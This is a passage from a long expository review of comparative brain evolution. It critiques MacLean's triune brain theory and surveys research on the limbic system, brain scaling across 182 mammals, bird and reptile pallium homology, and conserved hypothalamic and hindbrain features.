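In the amygdala, the lateral nucleus is larger than the basal nucleus in the human brain but smaller in every ape that Barger and colleagues list. The human figures for the hippocampus and amygdala in this comparison come from a single brain, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a second comparison, which included monkeys as well as apes, the striatum was the only human structure significantly smaller than predicted.

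The popular version of the theory, in which the brainstem is the reptilian brain, has a similar problem. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) reports that the human brainstem contains nuclei that researchers have not seen in other species. In *Beyond Cortex*, Chin, Chang and Holmes (2022) conclude that evolution has modified every system in the primate brain, and that psychologists have focused almost entirely on the cortex.

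### Restraint and conflict

MacLean's fourth claim depends on the older layers supplying the impulses and the newest one holding them back. But at rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia keep the motor centres inhibited until something releases them. Frost-Nylén and colleagues think this arrangement has probably helped to prevent unintended movements. Lampreys share it, so vertebrates seem to have restrained action in this way about 500 million years ago, using the structures that MacLean treated as the source of reptilian behaviour.

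The cortex often releases this brake by exciting the striatum, which silences the output neurons. It also excites motor centres directly. The neuroscientists Murray Sherman and Martin Usrey likewise stress how much the cortex relies on old motor circuits. The brainstem also influences the cortex, changing how closely cortical neurons synchronise their activity depending on whether the animal is asleep or awake.

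The frontal cortex inhibits some lower circuits, such as the one for the grasp reflex, but self-control need not be a struggle between reason and an animal brain. Cesario and colleagues use the example of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. Eating the first one at once may be the better choice if the experimenter is unreliable, although psychologists have traditionally treated waiting as a success of willpower. Every animal has to weigh immediate gains against possible later ones, so the choice is not unique to humans, and neither option belongs to an older part of the brain.

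People feel torn between urges and plans, and Cesario and colleagues suggest that this experience helps keep the idea of the triune brain popular. The feeling is evidence of competing options, but it doesn't show that those options are located in different layers of the brain.

### Whether the limbic system is one system

Neuroscientists still use the word "limbic" but disagree on what it covers. According to McGill University, the neuroanatomist Helmut Wicht joked that a discussion of the question among serious neuroanatomists soon turns into a brawl. MacLean had widened Papez's circuit by adding the amygdala, the septum and other structures.

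Barger and colleagues describe a more recent defence of the limbic system concept by Lennart Heimer and Van Hoesen, who argue that its structures adjoin one another and all contribute to emotion and motivation. Heimer and Van Hoesen also count the striatum and pallidum among the closely associated regions. These two form the core of MacLean's reptilian complex, so a limbic system with these boundaries would make his first two layers harder to separate.

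LeDoux has called for an end to the concept. As Pogliano summarises his view, emotions are functions that help an animal survive, and each may depend on a different brain system. A reader's comment below Freethought Blogs' *Psychologists don’t really believe that, do they?* records a 1996 newspaper exchange in which LeDoux described the limbic system as no longer valid. MacLean replied that anatomists like LeDoux thought only about fear and rage and forgot love. His complaint about the range of LeDoux's research was fair, but it gave no reason to think that fear and love depend on a single system.

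Others have looked for a compromise. Edmund Rolls titled a 2015 article *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system*. Rajmohan and Mohandas (2007), in *The limbic system*, concede that the system is "not empirically proven" but keep it as a functional concept. The limbic structures might also form a unit in a different sense, by growing and shrinking together in evolution, regardless of what each one does.

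### Trade-offs in brain size across mammals

The largest recent test of that idea is by Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*. They used measurements from 182 mammal species in 10 groups. Comparing volumes directly would mostly show that big brains have big parts, so they first had to allow for allometry, the regular way a part's size changes with the size of the whole.

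These regularities are strong. Chin and colleagues reproduce a 1995 analysis by Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington, in which ten divisions of the brain scaled predictably with brain size across 131 species. Finlay, who also co-wrote the 2026 study, and Darlington explained this by concerted evolution, in which the parts share a developmental programme, so a change in it enlarges them together. In the main alternative, mosaic evolution, natural selection can enlarge one functional system without the rest. Both processes may operate at once.

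Imam and colleagues compared each structure with a "core" that consisted of the medulla, midbrain, diencephalon and striatum. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the volumes:

ln(volume of structure) = α + β × ln(volume of core)

The slope β gives the rate of growth. A structure with a slope of 1 grows in proportion to the core, and one with a higher slope takes up a larger share of larger brains.

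| Structure | Slope (β) | Growth when the core grows tenfold | Actual volume in the nine-banded armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | 1.40 | about 25 times | 2.8 times smaller than expected |
| Hippocampus | 0.83 | about 7 times | 2 times larger than expected |
| Olfactory system | 0.66 | about 5 times | 1.5 times larger than expected |

Much of the difference between a mouse's neocortex and a monkey's therefore follows from brain size alone. The rest is the residual, the gap between a species' actual value and the value on the line. The armadillo, which finds its food largely by smell and mostly at night, has a hippocampus 464 cubic millimetres larger than the line predicts. Its neocortex is smaller than predicted, with a residual of about −1.0 on a logarithmic scale where twice the expected volume gives about +0.7. The squirrel monkey, which relies on sight, has a relatively large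 neocortex.

Across all 182 species, the residuals of the neocortex and the olfactory system had a correlation of −0.63, so mammals with more olfactory tissue than expected tended to have less neocortex. The hippocampus varied in the same direction as the olfactory system (r = 0.46), and so did the amygdala, the septum and the cortex next to the hippocampus. These are only tendencies, since the first correlation accounts for about 40 percent of the variation and the second for about 21 percent. Related species also resemble one another because of shared ancestry, so the 182 species are not independent data points. Imam and colleagues did not correct for this but refer to a 2007 study that did.

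The link between smell and the hippocampus needs explaining, because the hippocampus receives information from all the senses and is not mainly olfactory. Imam and colleagues propose that the hippocampus and the olfactory cortex share a type of wiring. In sight, touch and hearing, neighbouring points on the sense organ usually carry related information, and the neocortex keeps these points next to each other in its maps. Smells have no such layout, and the olfactory cortex represents each one by a scattered pattern of activity. The hippocampus represents events and places in much the same way. In chickadees, which hide food, each act of hiding produces its own pattern in the hippocampus, and the pattern returns when the bird retrieves that item.

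To test whether different types of information favour different types of wiring, the researchers used artificial neural networks for five tasks: images, speech, touch, simulated smells, and a memory task that required working out how things are related. They then arranged each network's responses on a flat 25-by-25 grid, using an algorithm that places similar responses side by side. On a scale from 0 (disorder) to 1 (order), the maps scored 0.90 for images, 0.89 for speech and 0.86 for touch, but only 0.11 for smell. The memory map was also disordered.

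The networks for vision, touch and hearing had local connections from the start, so their initial design could have determined the result. Imam and colleagues therefore also trained networks in which every input initially connected to every unit. Local connections still emerged for vision, touch and hearing, and scattered ones for smell. When the researchers restricted the smell and memory networks to local connections, performance dropped sharply. These results are good evidence that the tasks favour different wiring in artificial networks, but they don't establish that the same pressure shaped mammalian brains.

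Their last experiment simulated evolution. Each artificial brain had a fixed number of units, split into two domains by a movable boundary. One domain had local connections and handled vision, touch and hearing, while the other had scattered connections and handled smell and memory. In each of 50 rounds, the program kept the best 25 of 50 brains and generated 25 more with slightly different boundaries. When it selected only for smell, the memory part grew as well and the other domain shrank.

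That outcome follows almost directly from the simulation's design. The total number of units was fixed, and the program always divided each domain's units evenly among its tasks, so smell and memory had to grow together. The simulation shows that a single developmental control could produce the pattern in real mammals, but it does not show that one did. Imam and colleagues present it as a demonstration of principle.

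They conclude that the mammalian forebrain contains two systems that represent information differently, and that evolution shifts tissue between them. They reject the triune account, writing that all vertebrates share essentially the same segments from forebrain to spinal cord and that evolution has added none. A trade-off in tissue between species is also different from a conflict within one animal's brain.

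Their limbic system also differs from MacLean's. Because of its embryonic origin, they class the cingulate cortex, the structure MacLean considered most distinctively mammalian, with the neocortex rather than the limbic system. The hypothalamus belongs to their core, as part of the diencephalon. The data from the 182 species support the idea that a group of limbic structures tends to change size together, but not that the group is an emotional brain. The hippocampus, which belongs to the group, is again the clearest evidence against that.

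### Whether critics attack a caricature

Some of MacLean's critics have misdescribed his theory. One reader at Freethought Blogs complained that Cesario and colleagues first place the limbic system inside the reptilian brain and later describe it as a separate layer. Imam and colleagues similarly summarise the theory as giving reptiles a brain "up to" the limbic system, which MacLean assigned to early mammals. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* attributes to him the idea that every person has three independent consciousnesses, although he denied that the layers were fully autonomous.

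Correcting these mistakes doesn't rescue the theory, because the idea of a sequence was MacLean's own. In lectures in 1971 and 1972, he described an age of reptiles 250 million years ago, when speechless animals "began to crawl into the brain of man". The anatomist Anton Reiner summarised that sequence accurately when he reviewed MacLean's book in *Science* in 1990. Cesario and colleagues cite his review as a critique from the time. The lamprey evidence counts against Reiner's careful summary as much as against the cruder ones.

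Gerald Cory, who edited the 2002 volume in MacLean's defence, suggested repairing the theory by renaming the reptilian complex the "ancient amniote complex", or even the "early vertebrate complex". The second name fits the evidence from lampreys. But early vertebrates also had a pallium, so accepting that name means abandoning the claim that the layers were added in sequence, which made the theory an account of evolution.

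### What evolution did add

Critics of the triune brain sometimes overstate the case against new brain regions. Cesario and colleagues write that neurobiologists do not debate whether some cortical regions are newer in some mammals than in others. Yet Chin and colleagues, who reject the triune brain just as firmly, write that one of the most puzzling questions in neuroscience is how new cortical territories emerge and become part of existing networks. They also list new cell populations and new wiring paths among the changes in human evolution.

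Some additions to the brain are well established, so it would be wrong to replace MacLean's theory with the rule that evolution never adds anything. Only mammals have a six-layered neocortex, and only placental mammals have a corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the neocortex. Mammals and birds have also separately gained extra loops between the striatum and the pallium.

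Unlike MacLean's layers, these additions arose within divisions that all vertebrates share and became part of existing circuits, which changed as a result. McGill University likewise accepts only a limited part of MacLean's theory, namely that some brain structures are older than others and that human emotions involve circuits conserved across mammals. How much of the neocortex is new, apart from its six layers, depends on what the pallium of reptiles and birds can do.

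## What birds and reptiles have in place of a neocortex

Ludwig Edinger, one of the anatomists MacLean relied on, thought a bird's forebrain was nearly all basal ganglia. He judged mainly by appearance. In mammals, the cortex is a layered sheet and the striatum is a solid mass of cells beneath it. Most of a bird's forebrain is also a solid mass, so Edinger and his successors classed it as striatum and gave its parts names such as "neostriatum" and "hyperstriatum".

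Birds seemed to lack the tissue that mammals learn with, so neuroanatomists supposed that much of bird behaviour was reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, explains that this implied a bird would never learn what a mammal learns easily.

### The renaming of the bird brain

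From the 1960s, anatomists gathered evidence that the border between pallium and subpallium lies much lower in the bird brain than Edinger had thought. For example, dopamine fibres are dense throughout the mammalian striatum, but only near the bottom of the forebrain in birds. In 2002, specialists met at Duke University to replace the old names. Anton Reiner, who had reviewed MacLean's book in 1990, published the new system with colleagues in 2004.

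| Old name | New name | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperstriatum accessorium | Apical hyperpallium | Pallium |
| Hyperstriatum ventrale | Mesopallium | Pallium |
| Neostriatum | Nidopallium | Pallium |
| Ectostriatum | Entopallium | Pallium |
| Archistriatum | Arcopallium and parts of the amygdala | Mostly pallium |
| Paleostriatum augmentatum | Part of the striatum | Subpallium |
| Paleostriatum primitivum | Globus pallidus | Subpallium |

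Most of a bird's forebrain is therefore pallium, like the neocortex, so MacLean's reason for singling out the basal ganglia fails for birds as well as reptiles.

The reformers did not settle which part of the mammalian pallium each bird region corresponds to. They agreed that the nidopallium was not striatum, but did not agree on whether it was a kind of neocortex.

### The layout of the pallium in reptiles and birds

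Lizards, turtles and crocodiles have a small cortex with three layers, instead of the six in the neocortex. *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes* (Zaremba, 2025) describes a lateral cortex that receives signals about smell, a dorsal cortex that receives information from several senses, and a medial cortex that contributes to spatial memory, much as the hippocampus does in mammals. Below the cortex lies the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), whose neurons form clusters instead of layers. The front part of the DVR is the main destination of sensory signals from the thalamus.

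The only layered cortex left in birds is a small olfactory area. Where other reptiles have a dorsal cortex, birds have a set of cell clusters called the hyperpallium, or Wulst (German for "bulge"). It is large in owls. In chickens and finches it is small, and anatomists disagree about where it ends. The bird DVR is much larger than a lizard's and has three main regions, the mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium.

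The clusters look disorderly under a microscope, but their connections are orderly. Separate columns of neurons process sight, hearing and touch, and in each column a signal passes through three stations. Input neurons receive the signal from the thalamus, integrator neurons combine it with other signals inside the pallium, and output neurons send the result to the thalamus, brainstem or other targets. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues) describes the stations that anatomists have matched between birds and mammals.

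| Station | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR (visual circuit) | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Interstitial apical part |
| Integration | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intercalated and densocellular parts |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

A bird thus has two versions of the circuit, one in the DVR and one in the hyperpallium. This description is simplified. In mammals, some deep-layer neurons are integrators too. In birds, the lower part of the mesopallium also takes part, receiving signals from the entopallium and nidopallium and passing them to the arcopallium.

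The bird and mammal circuits also differ in their connections. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, integrator neurons send more feedback to the other two stations in birds than in mammals, especially to the input neurons. The input neurons of the bird DVR also connect directly to the striatum, which may help birds use what they see and hear to choose an action. The circuits are still very similar. In both groups, the sensory inputs form a map of the body, and fibres running from the inside of the pallium to its surface mark out columns.

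### Karten and Puelles

Harvey Karten discovered the similarity between the circuits in the 1960s. As a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he traced connections in the brains of pigeons and later of owls and chickens. In an influential 1969 paper, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. On this account, the DVR and the neocortex contain the same neurons in different arrangements, and mammals stack them in layers.

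A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, studied embryos and concluded instead that the DVR and the neocortex evolved separately, and that their circuits came to resemble each other by convergence. The neocortex grows from the dorsal pallium. Most of the DVR grows from the ventral pallium, which in mammals forms the olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala, while the mesopallium grows from the lateral pallium.

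Both arguments have gaps that also arise in the dispute over criteria for homology. Similar circuits can evolve independently, and a type of neuron may move to a new part of the embryo or begin to develop there.

Fernando García-Moreno, a neurobiologist at the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience, and his colleagues searched bird embryos for excitatory neurons that had formed in the dorsal pallium and then moved into the DVR, and reported in 2018 that there were none. Such neurons could have been true counterparts of neocortical neurons, which would have reconciled the two accounts.

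The other possibility is that the ventral pallium of birds makes the same types of neuron as the dorsal pallium of mammals. Anatomists first tested this with a handful of marker genes at a time, and the results were mixed. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* gives an example that supports Karten. In the zebra finch, neurons that receive sound signals from the thalamus express the gene *RORβ*, as the input neurons of layer 4 do. The evidence from output neurons gave him less support. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* reports a test of six genes typical of the deep layers of the neocortex. Two of them, *NR4A2* and *CTGF*, had activity patterns that fitted the circuit, but the other four did not.

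A few genes aren't enough to decide between the two accounts, because unrelated neurons may use the same gene for the same job. By the 2020s, researchers could measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, in embryos as well as adults, and compare the results with both accounts. *Science* published three papers that did this together in February 2025.

### The order in which the neurons form

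Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues asked whether chicks, mice and geckos build the circuit the same way. They injected embryos with a chemical label that dividing cells take up into new DNA. A cell that becomes a neuron soon afterwards stops dividing and keeps the label. By injecting chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 and examining them later, they could tell which neurons had formed early, midway or late. They did the same with gecko embryos on days 7, 11 and 15, and compared the results with the order in which neurons were already known to form in mice.

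| Circuit | Sector of the pallium | Circuit neurons that form first | Where the last neurons go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output neurons | Layers 2 and 3, as integrators |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output neurons | The deepest part of the cortex |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No fixed order | All three stations |
| Chick DVR (visual circuit) | Mainly ventral | Input neurons | The inner nidopallium, outside the circuit |
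| Gecko DVR | Ventral | Input neurons | The innermost part of the DVR |

The DVR develops in a similar order in chicks and geckos, but the neocortex develops in a different order. One stem cell in a mouse can generate every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, whereas the DVR circuit in a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places, one for the input and integrator stations and one for the output station.

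García-Moreno's group had earlier used the same labelling method on the cerebellum, whose ancestry is not in dispute, and found that its neurons form in nearly the same order across amniotes. The method can evidently detect a conserved sequence, so the differences in the pallium are less likely to be artefacts of the method.

The hyperpallium complicates the argument, however. It grows from the dorsal pallium, as the neocortex does, and most anatomists consider the two homologous. Yet its neurons form in a quick burst, and when a neuron forms does not predict which station it will join. If the order in geckos and mice goes back to their common ancestor, birds must have lost it in the hyperpallium. A lineage can therefore change when a region's neurons form without replacing the region, so a difference in timing alone cannot prove that the DVR has a separate origin. The gecko results also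 rest on only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests.

The researchers then compared gene activity in neurons that formed early, using 3,123 cells from chicks and 3,634 from mice. They pooled the data and used a program to group the cells by similarity. All four groups of inhibitory neurons were well mixed between the two species, but four of the six groups of excitatory neurons consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. The clearest match among the excitatory neurons was between cells in the chick mesopallium and a type of mouse neuron found in the deep layers of the cortex and near the claustrum. Cajal-Retzius cells are among the first neurons to form in mice, but the researchers found none in chicks.

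They also built a mathematical model to investigate why such different programmes produce similar circuits. The model had thousands of randomly connected neurons, and new ones were added at the rates measured in mice or chicks. The mouse and chick versions developed similar spontaneous activity. By one measure, the wiring was generally most random when the stations grew in the species' real order, and less random when the researchers shuffled that order. They take this as a sign that similar demands shaped both circuits. This evidence is weak because the model's neurons had no sensory task and their connections were random by design.

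Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, but say their methods can't rule out a common origin. The first amniotes might already have had the circuit, and its development might then have diverged in different lineages while its function stayed the same. They think this is less likely, partly because no one has described such a circuit in amphibians, and later research did not confirm an early report of one in fish. The lack of evidence in amphibians suggests that the circuit arose after amphibians and amniotes split, but a circuit that arose only once, in the earliest amniotes, would also be missing from amphibians.

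Their conclusion also depends on how they define homology. They treat neurons as homologous only if they develop in corresponding ways, and they class similar neurons of different embryonic origin as convergent. Other biologists would call such neurons homologous if enough of the same genes were active in them.

### Cell types and the DNA that controls them

Researchers can compare species without starting from this definition by cataloguing the adult cells first and asking about their origins afterwards. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) did this for the whole chicken pallium except the olfactory bulb in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. According to a 2024 preprint of the study, they measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and mapped where the various types lie. They collected similar data from the green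 anole and the mouse, then matched cell types across species with three different methods so that a match would not depend on the quirks of a single method.

Nearly all of the 17 types of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse. Most form in the subpallium and migrate into the pallium, and this source seems to have changed little, though their numbers and positions have changed more. One type found in a small part of the mouse amygdala occurs throughout the chicken's pallium. Another group, common in the mammalian cortex, makes up only about 6 percent of the chicken's inhibitory neurons.

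Excitatory neurons were much more varied. The chicken's hippocampal region has counterparts of at least two mammalian areas, the dentate gyrus and CA3, in the same relative positions. This agrees with the evidence that the medial pallium is an old and stable part of the brain. Elsewhere, neurons in the mesopallium resembled those of the mammalian claustrum and deep cortical layers, and some in the nidopallium resembled neurons of the olfactory cortex, but many neurons in the nidopallium and hyperpallium had no good match in the neocortex.

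These two regions lie at opposite ends of the pallium and come from different sectors of the embryo, yet their neurons are very similar in adult chickens. Erich Jarvis and colleagues had noticed the similarity years before and proposed that the bird pallium is one continuous system, with similar regions above and below. Critics replied that the two regions might have come to use the same genes independently, an argument that *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* reviews. Zaremba and colleagues followed the cells through development and found that their gene activity becomes similar only at a late stage. That favours the critics' explanation, but it also weakens a rule that Puelles's method relies on, because in birds, at least, the place where a neuron arises does not always determine what kind of neuron it becomes.

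Gene activity shows which genes a cell uses but not how the cell selects them. In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) investigated this selection by studying enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells when the right combination of proteins binds to them. They trained deep-learning models to recognise the combinations typical of each cell type and devised three measures of how well these agree between species. A model trained on chicken neurons can thus show whether a mouse neuron uses a similar combination, even if the rest of the DNA has changed.

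Enhancer patterns gave much the same result as gene activity. Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells had very similar patterns across amniotes, while excitatory neurons ranged from similar to dissimilar. The mesopallium again came closest to the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Because enhancers control a cell's identity, the mesopallial match is harder to explain as a coincidence in a few active genes.

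García-Moreno led one of the first two papers and jointly supervised the other, although Quanta Magazine describes them as the work of independent teams. Hecker and Kempynck work in Leuven and used a different kind of data, and their paper shares only one author with the one from Zaremba's group in Heidelberg. Their agreement about inhibitory neurons and the mesopallium is therefore the best check on the first two papers.

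### Who was right

Specialists interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether the findings supported Karten or Puelles. Maria Tosches of Columbia University, who studies how vertebrate brains develop and wrote a commentary on the papers for *Science*, said Puelles was right. Her laboratory had earlier found that the neocortex evolved independently of the reptilian DVR. Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas, though they would partly please Puelles. García-Moreno said both were right.

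Karten and Puelles disagree less about the data than about which claim matters most. Karten was right that birds and mammals process sensory signals through remarkably similar circuits, and that a bird's forebrain does far more than produce reflexes. He was probably wrong that the circuits consist of the same inherited neurons. Puelles was right about the embryonic origins and probably about convergence. But his map of sectors does not predict that the hyperpallium and nidopallium will end up alike, or that a lateral region such as the mesopallium will match the deep layers of the neocortex, which comes from the dorsal pallium.

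Zaremba's conclusion is closer to Puelles's view than to Karten's. She finds little support for the matches proposed on the basis of circuits, but she also rejects a one-to-one pairing of bird and mammalian regions. She describes a mosaic in which some types of excitatory neuron have survived in all three groups, though sometimes in different places, and others have changed too much to be matched.

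### The same cells in other arrangements

Chickens are a specialised kind of reptile, so comparing chickens with mice can't by itself show which has changed more. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) examined a turtle and a gecko. Turtles are more closely related to birds and crocodiles than to lizards. The researchers stained the brains for proteins and gene activity typical of particular regions, and made some whole brains transparent to reconstruct the regions in three dimensions.

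The medial cortex, the lateral cortex and the DVR had the same basic organisation in the turtle and the gecko. The dorsal cortex also contained two similar populations of neurons in both animals, but they were arranged differently. In the turtle, one population lies in front of the other, whereas in the gecko they form two layers, one on top of the other. The stains could not show whether the gecko's two layers come from the same stem cells, so Jiménez and colleagues offer a single origin only as the simplest interpretation.

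Each animal also had a structure that the other lacked. The turtle has a large mass of cells called the pallial thickening, which the researchers could not find in their gecko. The gecko has a round nucleus at the back of the pallium that receives chemical signals from the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell. The researchers interpret this nucleus as an enlarged part of the amygdala, which fits how geckos and their relatives sample scents with the tongue.

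Jiménez and colleagues compare the DVR mostly with the amygdala. Its front part receives sensory signals, as the lateral nucleus of the mammalian amygdala does, and its rear part sends signals to the hypothalamus and striatum, as the basal nuclei do. This comparison supports Puelles's view. It also makes "reptilian" and "limbic" awkward labels for separate layers, since the largest sensory region of a reptile's pallium may correspond in part to a limbic structure of mammals. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the last common ancestor of amniotes already had all these divisions. But turtles and geckos are both reptiles, so their similarity alone is evidence only that the first reptiles had them. The conclusion about the amniote ancestor depends on the similarities with mammals.

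Outside the amniotes, amphibians have a small and fairly simple pallium, although comparative studies have found a hippocampal region there too. In ray-finned fish, the pallium folds outward instead of inward as it grows, which reverses the order of its parts and makes them hard to match by position with those of other vertebrates.

Comparing cell types is one way around that difficulty. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* combined data on 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven species, from lampreys to humans. Cells of the same broad type, such as excitatory neurons, were generally more alike across species than cells of different types. This is compatible with the chicken studies, which compared much finer types within the excitatory group. Within that group, neurons from the bird nidopallium and hyperpallium clustered together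 and were more similar to neurons from the reptilian DVR than to those from the neocortex.

The fish pallium also does more sensory processing than older accounts described. In *Hierarchical sensory processing in zebrafish thalamocortical-like circuits*, Trinh, Ostenrath and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of neurons across the forebrain of young zebrafish. Each fish was less than a centimetre long and lay in clear gel under a microscope (Norwegian SciTech News, *The other road to a mind*). The experimenters showed the fish a flash of red light, sent a faint vibration through the water, or did both at once.

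Most of the information about light and vibration reached the pallium through the preglomerular complex, a group of cells that does the job the thalamus does in mammals. This complex kept the two kinds of information separate and sent them to different regions. Neurons towards the back of the pallium responded to only one of the signals, while some further forward responded to either. A few fired only when the flash and the vibration came together.

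The arrangement resembles that of the mammalian cortex, where the senses arrive separately and mix further on. The fish's relay station is probably not a thalamus in the strict sense, because most of its cells come from the embryonic midbrain. Trinh and colleagues describe the shared arrangement as convergent. Emre Yaksi, who led the work, is now comparing the cell types to find out whether fish and mammals inherited any of it from a common ancestor. He does not claim that a fish has an equivalent of the mammalian cortex. The experiment shows that a fish's pallium combines the senses, but nobody has tested what the coincidence-detecting neurons contribute to behaviour.

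### Complex behaviour without six layers

Birds are capable of flexible thought without a six-layered cortex, so the six layers are not necessary for it. According to Quanta Magazine, ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. An African grey parrot named Alex learned to count and to identify objects. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* adds toolmaking and causal reasoning to the list. It treats birds and the reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortical neurons settle in the wrong positions, as two cases in which a pallium works without the usual layers.

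Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Part of the explanation is that brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass, because bird neurons sit closer together. Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. Some of these birds have as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains.

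Birds and mammals both have far more neurons than non-avian reptiles, and most of the increase is in the cerebellum and telencephalon, as Zaremba notes. Fossil skulls suggest that early amniotes had relatively small brains and small telencephala, so the brain and telencephalon probably grew larger separately in the bird and mammal lineages.

Intelligence depends on how neurons connect as well as how many there are, and the three-station circuit may matter as much as the neuron count. The cell atlas comes from chickens, while the best evidence of planning and tool use comes from crows and parrots. Researchers can't yet say which features of the pallium make a crow cleverer than a chicken. But crows plan and use tools without a six-layered neocortex, so neither ability requires one. Layers may still have advantages, such as saving wiring.

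### What "homologue of the neocortex" can mean

The regions homologous to the neocortex are the dorsal cortex of lizards and turtles and the hyperpallium of birds, which, like the neocortex, develop from the dorsal pallium. The DVR corresponds instead to the olfactory cortex, the claustrum and part of the amygdala in mammals. These matches assume that the pallium has four sectors. They could still change, because some anatomists count six sectors, and the boundaries between sectors matter much less in Jarvis's continuous model.

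Most inhibitory neurons in the neocortex have homologues throughout the pallium of birds and other reptiles, but most of its excitatory neurons do not. The exceptions are neurons in the deep layers that resemble cells of the bird mesopallium. To that extent, MacLean was right to treat the neocortex as new in mammals, since most of its excitatory neurons are new as well as its six-layered structure. But many excitatory neurons in the bird pallium are equally new.

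If the circuit is homologous, the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had it, with all three stations working. Current evidence is against this for the DVR and the neocortex, but it comes mainly from when and where the neurons form and which genes they express, whereas Karten's claim was about connections. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest comparing how the axons grow and the synapses form in each group next, which would test his claim directly.

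## The hypothalamus and brainstem across vertebrates

The hypothalamus and brainstem vary more across vertebrates than their reputation as evolutionarily unchanged parts of the brain suggests. All vertebrates have both, and many of their neurons are easier to match between species than the excitatory neurons of the pallium. But species can use the same region differently. For example, two closely related species of mice respond differently to the same threat, and experimenters have traced the difference to the midbrain.

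### Hypothalamic neurons and their peptides

Many hypothalamic neurons release peptides, short chains of amino acids that act as hormones or signals between neurons. Genes encode these peptides, so biologists can trace their evolution by comparing genes across species.

Vasopressin and oxytocin are the best-known pair of hypothalamic peptides. In mammals, vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water, while oxytocin triggers contractions during birth and the release of milk. Each has nine amino acids, and they differ in only two. Most other vertebrates have close relatives of these peptides, with vasotocin in place of vasopressin and mesotocin or isotocin in place of oxytocin. Fish produce no milk, so some of the family's functions have changed even though the family itself has persisted.

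The neurons that control feeding are also widespread among vertebrates. In mice, hunger activates neurons that release agouti-related peptide (AgRP), and these neurons drive the animal to eat. Neighbouring neurons that make pro-opiomelanocortin (POMC) reduce eating. Zebrafish have both types in the hypothalamus, and fasting raises AgRP production, as it does in mice.

Vertebrates from lampreys to humans use gonadotropin-releasing hormone to control reproduction. It makes the pituitary gland release hormones that act on the ovaries and testes. The signals that control this hormone have changed more. Humans and mice need another peptide, kisspeptin, to go through puberty, but most birds seem to have lost the genes for it and reproduce without it.

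Some of these peptides are older than the vertebrates. Annelid worms, molluscs and nematodes have peptides related to vasopressin and oxytocin, and male nematodes that lack their version mate poorly. In the annelid *Platynereis*, the cells that make a vasotocin-like peptide express several of the same regulatory genes as hypothalamic cells in zebrafish. This suggests that the cell type, not just the peptide, goes back to a common ancestor of worms and fish. That ancestor need not have had a hypothalamus, because similar cells can exist in a much simpler nervous system.

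*Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) describes the front of the neural tube in amphioxus, a small marine relative of the vertebrates, as roughly homologous to the hypothalamus, and the rest as corresponding to the hindbrain and spinal cord.

Matching whole cell types is harder than matching peptides, even among rodents. In *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, Chen, Richardson and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in 52,121 deer mouse neurons from in and around the preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in mating and parenting. They sorted the neurons into 53 groups and compared these with an atlas of the same area in house mice. Neurons that release vasopressin or oxytocin stood out clearly, as did two kinds of neuron from the brain's daily clock.

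Of the 53 groups, 34 had a counterpart in the house mouse. The standard was lenient, since only 15 percent of a group's cells had to match the same mouse type. The other 19 are not necessarily new, because some may come from neighbouring tissue accidentally included in the dissection, and others have no distinctive pattern of gene activity.

### Hindbrain segments and the control of walking

In the embryo, the hindbrain forms a row of bulges called rhombomeres. Each has its own combination of active genes and produces its own set of neurons, including motor neurons that control the face and neck. The zoologist William Locy drew the bulges in a shark embryo in 1895, and mammals and birds have them too. Counts differ because the bulges towards the spinal cord are hard to see. *An illustrated summary of the prosomeric model* (Puelles, 2024) includes hidden segments that only gene activity and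 experiments reveal.

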